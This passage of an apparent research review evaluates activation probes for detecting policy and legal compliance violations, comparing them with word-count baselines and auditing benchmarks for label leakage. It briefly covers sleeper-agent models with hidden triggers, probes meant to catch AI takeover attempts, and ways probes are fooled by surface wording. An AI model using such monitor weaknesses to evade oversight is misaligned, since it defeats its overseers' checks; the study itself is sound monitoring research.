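| 10 from each source, about 100 in total | 0.707 | ±0.023 |
| Full pool | 0.728 | not given |

Ten pairs in total do no better in this test than random directions with the same choice of layers, which average 0.557. Ten pairs is about one per source, and the difference between two texts from one source probably reflects their subject and style more than anything the sources share. Ten pairs from each source, about a hundred in total, achieve most of the full pool's result. The full pool has roughly 2,900 labelled examples for the direction, about fourteen times as many as the hundred pairs contain, and adds only 0.021.

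As in the single-domain experiments, every condition used further labelled examples to choose the layer and the threshold. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that this result requires about ten pairs per source, not ten in total. The evidence shows only that ten pairs from a domain can determine a direction that ranks new cases from that domain well, if other labelled cases have already identified a suitable layer.

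### Does a closed-form probe need fewer labels?

A difference of means has no weights to fit, but Sadhu and colleagues found that this gives it no advantage over a trained probe when labels are scarce, contrary to what they had expected. Regularised logistic regression on the same activations tied with ICS or beat it at every size they tried, from 2 to 200 pairs. With ten pairs, logistic regression did better in fifteen of the twenty domains, although its average lead was only 0.003.

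An argument from an earlier post on probes helps explain why the results are so close. In an appendix to *Coup probes* (Roger, 2023), the author shows that logistic regression with a strong enough penalty on large weights finds the difference of means. Logistic regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a compliant text and −1 for a violating one. A large λ keeps the weights tiny, and for tiny weights each logarithm is approximately log 2 − yᵢ w·xᵢ/2. With n texts in each class, the sum then depends on the data only through the two class averages, and the minimum is at

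w ≈ n(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / (2λ)

In the earlier example with two texts in each class, the difference between the averages was (3, 4). With λ = 1,000, the formula gives weights of about (0.003, 0.004). Their direction is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the difference-of-means probe's.

The formula also suggests that logistic regression should stay close to the difference of means when there are few examples, because the weights grow with n/λ and the penalty dominates when n is small. With more examples and the same penalty, the approximation becomes inaccurate, and logistic regression can use the spread of the examples. This fits the conclusion of Sadhu and colleagues that ICS is approximately what the regularised probe learns from a small sample. The remaining advantage of ICS is that it needs no optimiser and no search for a good λ, though both methods need labelled examples to choose the layer.

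Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels to find its direction, shows how much the labels for the layer can matter. For each pair of texts, the method assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the first and the second text have the property of interest, and it looks for a direction that minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to one, and the second is small if one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

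Sadhu and colleagues computed the CCS direction without labels and got an AUROC of 0.917 when they used labels to choose the layer, but only 0.69 when they chose the layer without them. The 0.917 is therefore not the AUROC of a detector built without labels. A low loss shows only that a direction separates the two texts in each pair, and those texts may differ in many ways besides compliance. Finding a good layer doesn't always take many labels, though, since ICS lost very little with a fixed layer.

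### One positive example, or a question with two answers

In *Coup probes*, Roger proposed training probes on examples that people make up, because developers are unlikely to have many real examples of an AI system trying to take control from them. He tested the idea on a harmless substitute, detecting advice on how to commit theft. He trained a strongly regularised logistic regression on Llama-2-7B-Chat activations from 43 answers with such advice and 1,000 ordinary answers. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught all 46 theft answers in the validation set.

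Roger also reports very high performance with a single theft example in training. However, the probe treated every token position in an answer as a separate training point, and answers could be up to 64 tokens long, so one example could supply up to 64 training points. The probe also needs labelled ordinary examples, of which the main experiment had a thousand, though these are easy to get when violations are rare. The task was fairly easy too, because theft advice differs from ordinary answers in its subject. A linear classifier on BERT, a much smaller language model, did far worse, which suggests that the task wasn't trivial, but Roger says he didn't try hard to make that classifier work. He gave a 10% chance that some of his results were wrong.

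In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then write vulnerable code or insult the user. The probes used generic contrast pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" or "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99. They also performed well across several base models, triggers and training methods.

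Such pairs take almost no effort to write and don't require anyone to label real cases. However, Anthropic attributes the result to a very prominent direction along which these models represent whether they are about to misbehave. The direction may be so prominent because researchers had trained one specific switch into each model. A company can't assume that its model represents compliance with a data retention rule in the same way.

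### The kind of example can matter more than the number

ICS was stable across the fifty random draws of pairs from one collection, but those draws don't test the effect of writing the pairs differently. The DynaBench results suggest that how the pairs are written matters far more than which ones are drawn, since ICS fell to chance accuracy when its calibration examples came from a different source than the test conversations. More examples from the same calibration source would probably not have helped, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the examples share.

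Sadhu and colleagues found a similar contrast with GradSafe, a training-free detector that compares gradients instead of activations. On the compliance cases, GradSafe reached an AUROC of 0.564 with its original safety reference examples and 0.908 after they replaced those with sixteen compliance pairs. They also cite Natarajan and colleagues (2026) on detecting deception, and summarise that work as finding that the choice of pairs accounts for most of the gains.

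Roger also tested probes on theft advice in French. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they caught a larger share of theft answers with one French example in training than with 43 English ones. A company with little time for labelling may therefore gain more from collecting a few examples of the exact format, language and type of case it will monitor than from adding more examples like those it already has.

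### Adding a few examples from deployment

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this strategy on a larger scale. Their probes detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as conversations about medical treatment. They trained the probes by gradient descent on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, so the probes were not training-free. On six other datasets, a probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC of 0.916.

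They then continued training the probe on a few labelled examples from the datasets it would monitor, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. As few as 32 of these real examples significantly improved the probe, and with more it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted as a judge. A probe trained on both synthetic and real examples did better than one trained only on real examples, even when there were 256 of them, though the synthetic examples helped most when there were few real ones.

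The figure of 32 also excludes the labels used to choose the probe design. McKenzie and colleagues chose their main design by its average score on four development sets, which together contain 1,908 labelled examples. A company that copies the design can skip this step, but it can't be sure that the same design is best for its own data. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, though manual checks showed substantial agreement with those labels.

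A probe that averages over all tokens did best on small training sets, but with more examples it was overtaken by an attention probe, which also learns how much weight to give each token. The last-token probe did poorly throughout, although reading the last token works best for ICS. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation. The best design for a small sample therefore depends on where in the text the evidence lies, so a compliance team can't simply copy it from another task.

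### Replacing labels with a question

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) studies a method that needs fewer labels but more computation. In "prompted probing", the monitor places the text in a new prompt that asks a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it contains violence. The probe then reads the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. The question should make the relevant information easier to separate at that position, so the probe has less to learn from labels.

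Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o. Their data included 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, about 10,000 film reviews and 10,000 answers to factual questions. They trained logistic regression probes with and without the added question, and varied the number of training examples. They report that the question significantly improved the probes, especially when training data were scarce or differed from the test data.

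This method loses some of the computational savings, because the model has to process the text again with the question added. Putting the question before the text requires a full run for each category, while putting it only at the end lets the model process the text once and reuse that work for every category. A monitor with a hundred short rules would then need one run over the conversation and a hundred short additions. The experiments did not cover written rules, so the gain for compliance monitoring remains untested.

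Once the model has read the question, the monitor could also use the model's answer directly, which takes no labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing found this to be a reasonable baseline, but one that probes could beat substantially with enough training data. A team with only a handful of labels and enough compute for the extra run should therefore compare its probe with the model's answer before collecting more labels.

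## Which baselines must a probe beat before it is credited?

A probe's high score is evidence that it detects more than word choice only if it beats detectors too simple to judge compliance. ICS beats such baselines on average, but only by a small margin, and it narrowly failed a test that Sadhu and colleagues set in advance.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. A probe ranks unseen cases well, so its score can predict the label.
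2. A bag-of-words model ranks the same cases equally well.
3. A bag-of-words model can't compare a record with a rule.
4. A detector can therefore rank these cases well without comparing anything.
5. The probe's high score is therefore no evidence that the probe depends on such a comparison.

If word counts predict the labels in a test set, a probe that does well on it might still track something deeper than wording, but the test set can't show this. Suppose that, before the test, we think there is a 30% chance that a probe tracks compliance and a 70% chance that it tracks only wording. If word counts predict the labels, either kind of probe would probably do well, say with probability 0.8, so a good result leaves the chance that it tracks compliance at 30%. If word counts are useless, a probe that tracks compliance would still do well with probability 0.8, but one that tracks only wording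 would rarely do well, say with probability 0.1. A good result then changes the odds from 3:7 to 3 × 0.8 : 7 × 0.1, or 2.4 : 0.7, and raises the chance that the probe tracks compliance to 77%.

The probe often does slightly better than the bag-of-words model. A small lead shows that the probe picks up something word counts miss, but this could be the text's tone or a typical turn of phrase. Testing these explanations requires other baselines.

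### Hypothesis-only baselines and control tasks

The same argument was made earlier about natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Poliak et al. (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models that saw only the hypothesis. These models did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten datasets, probably because features such as word choice gave the answer away. For example, if the people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", a model could recognise many contradictions without the premise.

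Poliak and colleagues recommended comparing every new model with a version of itself that sees only hypotheses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this baseline. Compliance cases have a similar structure, with the rule as the premise and the scenario as the hypothesis. If a detector scores as well when it sees only the scenario, its score isn't evidence that it applies the rule.

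Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. In part-of-speech tagging, for instance, a probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for this: give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabel all the texts with these tags and train the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is

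selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that can learn random tags almost as well as real ones has low selectivity, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and on a control task with random tags, can also mislead. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It was the least selective probe in that comparison, although another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Each random tag depends on the word it belongs to, and activations contain information about which word that is, so the measure is wrong to assume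 that they contain nothing about the tags.

The original control task would not be very useful for testing a compliance probe. Each case is a different text, so random labels on the calibration cases have no relation to the labels on the test cases, and almost any detector would score about 0.5. A useful control has to keep the pattern that the probe might rely on.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs averaged 0.284 higher than the control probes' on one model and 0.263 higher on another, so position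 alone can't explain their performance. A compliance study could likewise shuffle labels among cases of similar length or sentiment.

### Which explanation each baseline tests

Sadhu and colleagues chose seven baselines before running any experiments. Four of them use only the text:

- **Length** tests whether violations are simply longer or shorter. On this data, length explains little.
- **Keywords** are a cruder version of the bag-of-words model, which learns its own word weights.
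- **TF-IDF**, the bag-of-words model, had an average AUROC of 0.896.
- **VADER** estimates sentiment by looking up words in a list of positive and negative ratings.

The other three use the same language model as ICS. One is a sentiment direction, which separates positive from negative film reviews in the model's activations. Although it was fitted without any compliance cases, its average AUROC of 0.914 was the highest of any single baseline. Descriptions of violations probably sound more negative than descriptions of compliant conduct.

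With two labelled pairs, ICS reached only 0.888, so a company with so few examples might do better with the sentiment direction from film reviews. With ten pairs, ICS beat that direction by 0.025.

Another baseline is the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless instructions. It reached 0.863, again without using compliance examples to find the direction. A probe that did no better could be detecting general harmfulness.

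The last baseline is the model's own answer to a yes-or-no question about the case. If that answer is as accurate as the probe, we have little reason to calibrate a probe. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.2-1B generated five verdicts for each case. Choosing among them by ICS gave the right verdict 87.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the model's yes-or-no answer. But a one-billion-parameter model answers such questions poorly. Larger models should do better, while ICS barely improves with model size, so this baseline might be much harder to beat on a large model.

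The seven baselines don't include the best bag-of-words model that the study tested. When Sadhu and colleagues gave TF-IDF only the scenario, without the rule, its average AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.931, higher than the 0.925 from picking the best of the seven baselines in each domain. Including a scenario-only model, as the work on hypothesis-only baselines recommends, would probably have reduced ICS's lead.

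### The pre-registered test

Before the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues committed to the criterion that ICS must beat the best of the seven baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least twelve of the twenty domains. It did so in eleven. The table shows eight of the domains.

| Domain | Test pairs | ICS | Best baseline | Difference | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | 100 | 0.964 | 0.894 (sentiment direction) | +0.070 | yes |
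| US health privacy (HIPAA) | 100 | 0.983 | 0.941 (sentiment direction) | +0.042 | yes |
| California privacy (CCPA) | 100 | 0.986 | 0.946 (TF-IDF) | +0.040 | yes |
| Electronic money | 100 | 0.995 | 0.970 (sentiment direction) | +0.025 | yes |
| Crypto finance | 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 (sentiment direction) | +0.012 | no |
| Content policy of X | 100 | 0.936 | 0.928 (TF-IDF) | +0.008 | no |
| EU data protection (GDPR) | 100 | 0.863 | 0.862 (sentiment direction) | +0.001 | no |
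| Academic integrity | 36 | 0.963 | 0.993 (TF-IDF) | −0.030 | no |
| Mean of all twenty | | 0.952 | 0.925 | +0.027 | 11 of 20 |

To test for significance, Sadhu and colleagues drew 2,000 random resamples of the test pairs in each domain and recalculated the difference each time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference had to exclude zero. Because twenty comparisons can easily produce a few lucky results, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/20. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the detectors were equally good.)

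An earlier count had found thirteen passes, but two errors had inflated it. A filter that selected baselines by the start of their names had silently dropped the sentiment direction. One domain also passed only because of a rounding error. Its p-value of 0.03 at rank twelve equalled the limit of 0.05 × 12/20, but the code calculated the equivalent ratio, 0.03 × 20/12, as 0.0499… instead of 0.05. Sadhu and colleagues then counted the domain as a failure.

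That decision is open to question, because the usual form of the correction counts a p-value exactly equal to its limit as a pass. Since the tie was at rank twelve, the usual form might have produced the twelve passes that ICS needed. A slightly different set of random resamples could also have broken the tie in either direction. The difference between eleven and twelve passes therefore shouldn't affect how the probe is judged.

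The number of passes also depends on how many test pairs each domain has. All five domains with fewer than a hundred test pairs failed, compared with four of the other fifteen. Sadhu and colleagues single out data protection and fundamental rights as failures that neither small samples nor near-perfect baselines explain. By their table, X's content policy is another, because it has a hundred test pairs and its best baseline scores lower than the ones ICS beat in health privacy and electronic money.

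ICS scored higher than the best baseline in seventeen of the twenty domains, but its average lead across all of them was only 0.027. This comparison somewhat disadvantages ICS, because picking the best of seven baselines separately in each domain favours baselines that scored well by chance. The lead was 0.038 over the sentiment direction alone and 0.056 over TF-IDF alone. The lead over TF-IDF stayed between 0.053 and 0.068 on all twelve models tested, but the full pre-registered test covers only the smallest of those models.

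### Why a random direction scores 0.714

Sadhu and colleagues also tested 200 random directions, choosing the best of the seventeen layers for each one as they did for ICS. The average AUROC on the test slice, which they call the selection null, was 0.714, even though a random direction at a fixed layer should average about 0.5.

A random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the difference between compliant and violating activations, so it separates the two classes a little. It ranks them in the correct order in some layers and in reverse in others. If its AUROC is 0.35 in one layer and 0.65 in another, the average is 0.5, but choosing the better layer gives 0.65.

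Choosing the best of seventeen layers can produce a large gain. The highest of seventeen independent values from a normal distribution averages about 1.79 standard deviations above the mean. If a random direction's AUROC varied independently between layers with a standard deviation of 0.12, the best layer would average 0.5 + 1.79 × 0.12, or about 0.71. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real variation is probably larger.

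The 0.714 comes from new test cases, not the ones used to choose the layer, so the random direction does detect some violations at the chosen layer. Its only information about compliance comes from the labels used to make that choice. The selection null therefore shows how much detection can come from using labels only to choose the layer.

The same procedure raised the scores of random directions to between 0.50 and 0.65 on tests of truth and sentiment, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 when the layer was fixed. The effect persisted with more examples, and random directions still scored 0.586 on film reviews with 2,000 pairs. We should expect this, because the angle between a random direction and the useful one doesn't depend on the number of examples.

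A bag-of-words model has no layers to choose from, so its null is 0.5. TF-IDF is 0.396 above its null and ICS is 0.238 above its own, but these margins don't show that TF-IDF is the better detector, because Sadhu and colleagues rightly warn against comparing differences from unequal starting points. However, they make such a comparison themselves with the refusal direction, which had more settings to choose from and exceeded its null of 0.775 by 0.089. They divide 0.089 by 0.238 and conclude that harmfulness accounts for roughly 37% of ICS's margin over its null.

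A small change to ICS shows why such comparisons are unreliable. Using one fixed layer for all domains costs ICS less than 0.01, so its AUROC would stay above 0.94. But a random direction at a fixed layer averages about 0.5, which would put ICS about 0.44 above its null, ahead of TF-IDF. The detector would have become slightly worse, while its margin over the null would have almost doubled. (Choosing the shared layer also takes some labels, so the true null would be a little above 0.5.)

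The selection null fairly tests whether the ICS direction is better than an arbitrary one, and ICS passes easily. To judge whether ICS detects violations better than TF-IDF, we should compare their AUROCs on the same test cases (0.952 for ICS and 0.896 for TF-IDF) and count the labels each method used. ICS has a small but real advantage over a bag of words on new cases, so Sadhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the advantage disappears once each method is measured against its own null.

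### What remains after removing surface features

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of simple text features. They used linear regression to predict the probe's score from lexical content, sentiment, length and entropy (a measure of unpredictability), then kept only the part of the score that these features didn't explain. For example, if the features predicted a score of 2.0 and the actual score was 2.6, they would keep 0.6.

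The remainder had an AUROC of 0.771. Random directions put through the same process averaged 0.587, and the remainder beat them in 18 of the 20 domains. The activations therefore carry some information about the label that these four features don't capture.

That information may still have little to do with compliance. Linear regression removes only linear effects of the features it includes, so a telling phrase or a particular word order could still affect the remainder. If serious violations naturally call for more negative language, removing the effect of sentiment also removes part of what a good detector should respond to. The 0.771 result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the activations track compliance.

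### Activations cannot contain more than the text

Sadhu and colleagues write their hypothesis as

I(a(x); Y | S(x)) > 0

where a(x) is the activation for text x, Y is the label and S(x) stands for the surface features. The mutual information I measures how much the activation reduces our uncertainty about the label if we already know the surface features.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves a result that may seem to contradict this:

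I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here A is again the activation, but O is everything an observer can see, including the full text. A fixed model computes its activations from the text, so A = f(O) for some function f. Anyone with the text and enough computing power could calculate the activation, so seeing it adds no information. Any detector h that uses the activation can be written as h(f(O)), which is a detector that uses the text.

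The two statements are compatible because surface features contain less information than the full text. In the deletion example, swapping the two numbers reverses the verdict without changing the word counts. If both versions are equally likely, word counts leave one bit of uncertainty about which is the violation. An activation that encodes which number belongs to the rule would remove that uncertainty, but it adds no information to the full text, which already determines the verdict.

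A probe can still make the information easier to use. A text classifier could learn to do everything the language model does if it had unlimited data and computing power, but not from ten labelled pairs. The language model has already processed the text, so a simple boundary between its activations may be enough to separate the cases. Gao says this advantage needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of how quickly the two methods improve with more labels. For ICS, a useful test would be to train a TF-IDF classifier on the same ten pairs and measure how far it falls behind.

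The proof also requires the observer to have everything the model used. If the model read a confidential file but an auditor sees only its final answer, the activations may contain information that the auditor lacks. A probe that beats a baseline given only the answer therefore doesn't show that activations are better than text, because the baseline had less text than the model.

### Independent comparisons with text baselines

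Gao compared activation probes with text-based baselines on four tasks, none of which involved applying a written rule. The baseline for high-stakes conversations, the task from McKenzie and colleagues, used only words. The other three baselines also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Task | Text baseline | Activation probe | Both combined |
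|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes conversations | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Predicting refusals | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Predicting when an agent will follow malicious instructions | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Predicting when a web agent will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

The activation probe had a higher AUROC on every task, but never by more than 0.036. A small difference in AUROC can still matter in practice. On high-stakes conversations, adding activations to the text baseline raised AUROC by only 0.018, but it raised recall from 38% to 64% at a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. On the two agent tasks, Gao found no reliable gain from adding activations.

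Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined trained probes that detect malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test requests from the same datasets as the training requests. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets. The probes' accuracy was therefore weak evidence that they detected harmfulness.

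Wang and colleagues then tested directly what the probes responded to. They used GPT-4o to make malicious requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these requests as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove that structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

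These experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison with naive Bayes, because they change one feature of the text and measure the effect on the probe. But some of the rewritten requests, like the one about making "a bread", are odd English, and a probe may behave unpredictably on odd text. The malicious and harmless requests in the training data came from different collections, so a probe could easily succeed by recognising the style of each collection rather than whether a request was malicious.

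When Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether a request was safe, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate, including on collections where the probes missed most malicious requests. The models could therefore make the distinction that the probes had failed to learn, which is a good reason to include the model's own answer among the baselines.

### Does a tie matter if the detector works?

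A company may care only about finding violations, not how the detector finds them. Sadhu and colleagues note that other researchers welcome strong TF-IDF results because they mean that a low-compute filter on an ordinary processor may be enough. This view is reasonable, but if a probe only ties with a bag-of-words model, that is a reason to use the bag-of-words model, which doesn't need access to activations. A probe is still attractive if the activations are already available. Similarly, Gao points out that when detectors run in sequence, a low-compute probe can be useful for selecting which cases go to a check that needs more compute, even if the probe adds no predictive value of its own.

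Detectors with similar AUROCs can also fail in different situations. When Sadhu and colleagues paraphrased the cases, ICS lost less accuracy than TF-IDF in eighteen of the twenty domains. But a compliant-sounding sentence at the end of a case caused errors far more often in ICS than in TF-IDF. A company should therefore consider whether its records are more likely to vary in wording or to end with such a sentence.

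ICS beat TF-IDF on the main compliance data, and the practical difference may be larger than the difference in AUROC. At thresholds that caught 95% of violations, ICS flagged 16% of compliant cases and TF-IDF flagged 43%. The ICS figure is uncertain because another table in the study gives it as 28%, but both figures are well below 43%. On sources missing from the calibration data, however, the two methods had the same average AUROC.

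A company that cares only about detection must also assume that the same words will keep predicting the same verdicts. If it extends its retention limit, a record can become compliant without any change to its text. A bag-of-words model whose only input is the records would keep flagging it. If a probe has done no better than such a model, the company has no evidence that the probe's verdicts would reflect the new limit.

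## Which test sets can show that a probe adds anything?

A test set can show that a probe adds something only if simpler detectors, fitted on the same labelled examples, can't predict the labels from the wording. Sadhu and colleagues checked seven public compliance benchmarks and judged only two usable. Neither tests compliance with laws or company policies, and ICS has no clear advantage on either benchmark.

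### How a verdict leaks into the wording

Suppose someone writes two cases for the ninety-day deletion rule, one violating and one compliant. In the first, the company "ignored its schedule and kept the data for four hundred days". In the second, it "reviewed its records and deleted the data after sixty". The numbers determine the verdicts, but a reader who has never seen the rule could guess both verdicts from "ignored" and "reviewed", because the writer knew each verdict in advance and chose words that fit it.

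Real cases have the same problem if someone describes them after the decision. A summary of a fine tends to include the facts that justified the fine and leave out the ones that didn't matter. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary still indicates the label whenever the text is written after the verdict.

### Deleting the outcome was not enough

*OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used a search agent built on the language model Grok-4.1 to collect 106,009 cases for 12,985 rules. For each rule, the agent searched official websites for related cases, discarded those that didn't fit and summarised the background and outcome of the rest. The agent had access to the outcome when it wrote the background.

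One published example applies the EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces to ROBORDER, a border surveillance project that ran from 2017 to 2020. The case background mentions "strict ethical guidelines" and says that the project avoided prohibited law enforcement. Both statements hint at the outcome, and deleting the separate outcome field would not remove them. The project also ended years before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so the label can hardly come from a regulator who applied this rule.

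When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the outcome from every case and rebuilt ICS, its average AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. This shows that the outcome isn't necessary, since the scenario also reveals the label. They go slightly too far in concluding that the probe doesn't read the stated outcome, because the original probe may have used it and the rebuilt one may have used other clues. The deletion was still worthwhile, because trivial baselines were close to perfect on the original texts, which left a probe almost nothing to add.

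The dataset's quality checks could not have found this problem, because Hu and colleagues had three doctoral students rate 2,220 cases for how relevant each rule was to its case, not for whether the verdict was right or easy to guess. Qwen2.5-3B reached an average F1 of 88.6% on the benchmark, above the 85.6% of Grok-4.1, the much larger model used to build the dataset. Hu and colleagues see this as a sign that small models could monitor compliance at scale, but the small model may also have done well because the texts made the verdicts easy to guess.

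How much could a probe still add on such data? In the notation used earlier for activations a(x), labels Y and surface features S(x), the limit is

I(a(x); Y | S(x)) ≤ H(Y | S(x))

where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the surface features. If the wording settles every label, H is zero and no probe can add anything. Sadhu and colleagues argue that OmniCompliance is close to this point. But their bag-of-words model misclassifies about 18% of the cases, which only tells us that H is at most

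0.18 × log₂(1/0.18) + 0.82 × log₂(1/0.82) ≈ 0.68 bits

out of 1 bit for evenly split labels. A better word-based model might reduce this a lot. On the evidence so far, though, the wording predicts most of the labels without settling them.

### The audit of seven compliance benchmarks

Sadhu and colleagues also compared ICS with simple word-based models on DynaBench and five other benchmarks. *SafePyramid* (2026) pairs conversations with safety rules, some of which depend on one another. *CompliBench* (2026) contains dialogues with inserted violations. AIReg-Bench contains documentation that human experts judged against AI regulation. FlexBench contains content moderation decisions at different levels of strictness. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response followed instructions such as a length limit.

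| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Bag of words (AUROC) | ICS (AUROC) | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | summaries of decided cases | 0.896 | 0.952 | unusable |
| DynaBench | writers' plans for each conversation | 0.982 | 0.784 | unusable |
| SafePyramid | construction with language models | above 0.90 | 0.871 | unusable |
| AIReg-Bench | human experts | 0.957 | 0.943 | unusable |
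| CompliBench | inserted violations | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | content moderation decisions | 0.802 | 0.832 | usable |
| IFEval | a checking program | 0.574 | 0.628 | usable |

A benchmark counts as unusable if the bag-of-words score is high and ICS doesn't significantly beat it. The cutoff for "high" seems to lie between 0.879, CompliBench's borderline score, and 0.895, the score of a safety benchmark that failed. A slightly lower cutoff would raise the number of unusable compliance benchmarks from four to five.

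OmniCompliance fits the criterion least well, because ICS leads the listed bag-of-words score of 0.896 by 0.056. The audit describes its word-based models as never taking the rule as input, but the model that scored 0.896 uses both the rule and the scenario. The scenario-only model scored 0.931, which reduces the lead to 0.021. Listing that score in the table would make the verdict easier to defend.

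Sadhu and colleagues also claim that the probe's advantage is largest on the benchmarks least able to test it. This isn't a general pattern in their results. ICS has its largest lead over the bag of words on OmniCompliance, but it trails on the other three unusable benchmarks, and its lead on IFEval is almost as large.

### Where the labels leak

DynaBench conversations leak their labels because each verdict was planned before the conversation was written. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) first chose a type of business risk and a type of failure for each test case. They wrote a policy and a short description of how the agent would break or comply with it, and a language model then helped write the conversation. A bag-of-words model given only the conversation can detect patterns left by this planning. The labels themselves seem fairly accurate, since annotators who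 checked 25 test cases agreed with 96% of the labels.

A detector can score well on SafePyramid from the rule alone. A word-based model given only the rule scores above 0.90 at every level of difficulty, while one given only the conversation scores exactly 0.500. This would happen if, for example, most cases about one rule were violations and most cases about another were compliant. A detector could then learn which rules usually go with violations, without using the conversation.

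Expert labels don't solve the problem. On AIReg-Bench, which has them, a bag-of-words model that reads only the document still reaches 0.957. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to writing style, because each document was meant to be compliant or non-compliant before any expert saw it. Expert review can make the labels more accurate without making them harder to predict from style. The benchmark also has only 120 documents, so the gap of 0.014 between the bag-of-words model and ICS is weak evidence of which is better.

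In CompliBench, the data stored with each dialogue turn also reveals whether the turn is a violation. To produce a violation, the pipeline changes the guideline that the agent follows, and 823 of the 830 violating turns still carry the changed guideline. A detector that reads this field reaches 0.990. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the field, and a detector based on the words still reached 0.879.

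TRIDENT, the collection of professional questions in finance, law and medicine, has a cruder leak. One class in its original texts consists of requests and the other of advice, so a bag-of-words model separates them with an AUROC of 0.999. When Sadhu and colleagues compared only responses with responses, the bag-of-words model still reached 0.910, against 0.802 for ICS.

These leaks mainly help detectors that learn from a benchmark's own labelled cases. A language model given only the rule and the conversation cannot learn which SafePyramid rules usually go with violations, so the leaks don't undermine the finding in *SafePyramid* that ten leading language models and five guard models were far from reliable. There is more reason to doubt the finding in *CompliBench* that a small judge fine-tuned on the benchmark's data matched or beat much larger models, even in unseen domains. The same pipeline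 inserted the violations in every domain, so the judge may have learned to recognise the insertions.

### Safety benchmarks leak less

The audit also covered seven safety benchmarks, where the question is whether a text is harmful.

| Benchmark | Bag of words (AUROC) | ICS (AUROC) | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.903 | 0.884 | unusable |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.895 | 0.903 | unusable |
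| OpenAI Moderation | 0.850 | 0.893 | usable |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.836 | 0.809 | usable |
| WildGuard | 0.826 | 0.918 | usable |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.811 | 0.752 | usable |
| BeaverTails | 0.766 | 0.782 | usable |

Five of these seven benchmarks are usable, compared with two of the seven compliance benchmarks. However, ICS averages only slightly higher than the bag of words, at 0.849 to 0.841, and the bag of words is clearly ahead on both versions of Aegis. ICS has a convincing lead on WildGuard, but none of these benchmarks includes a rule for the probe to apply.

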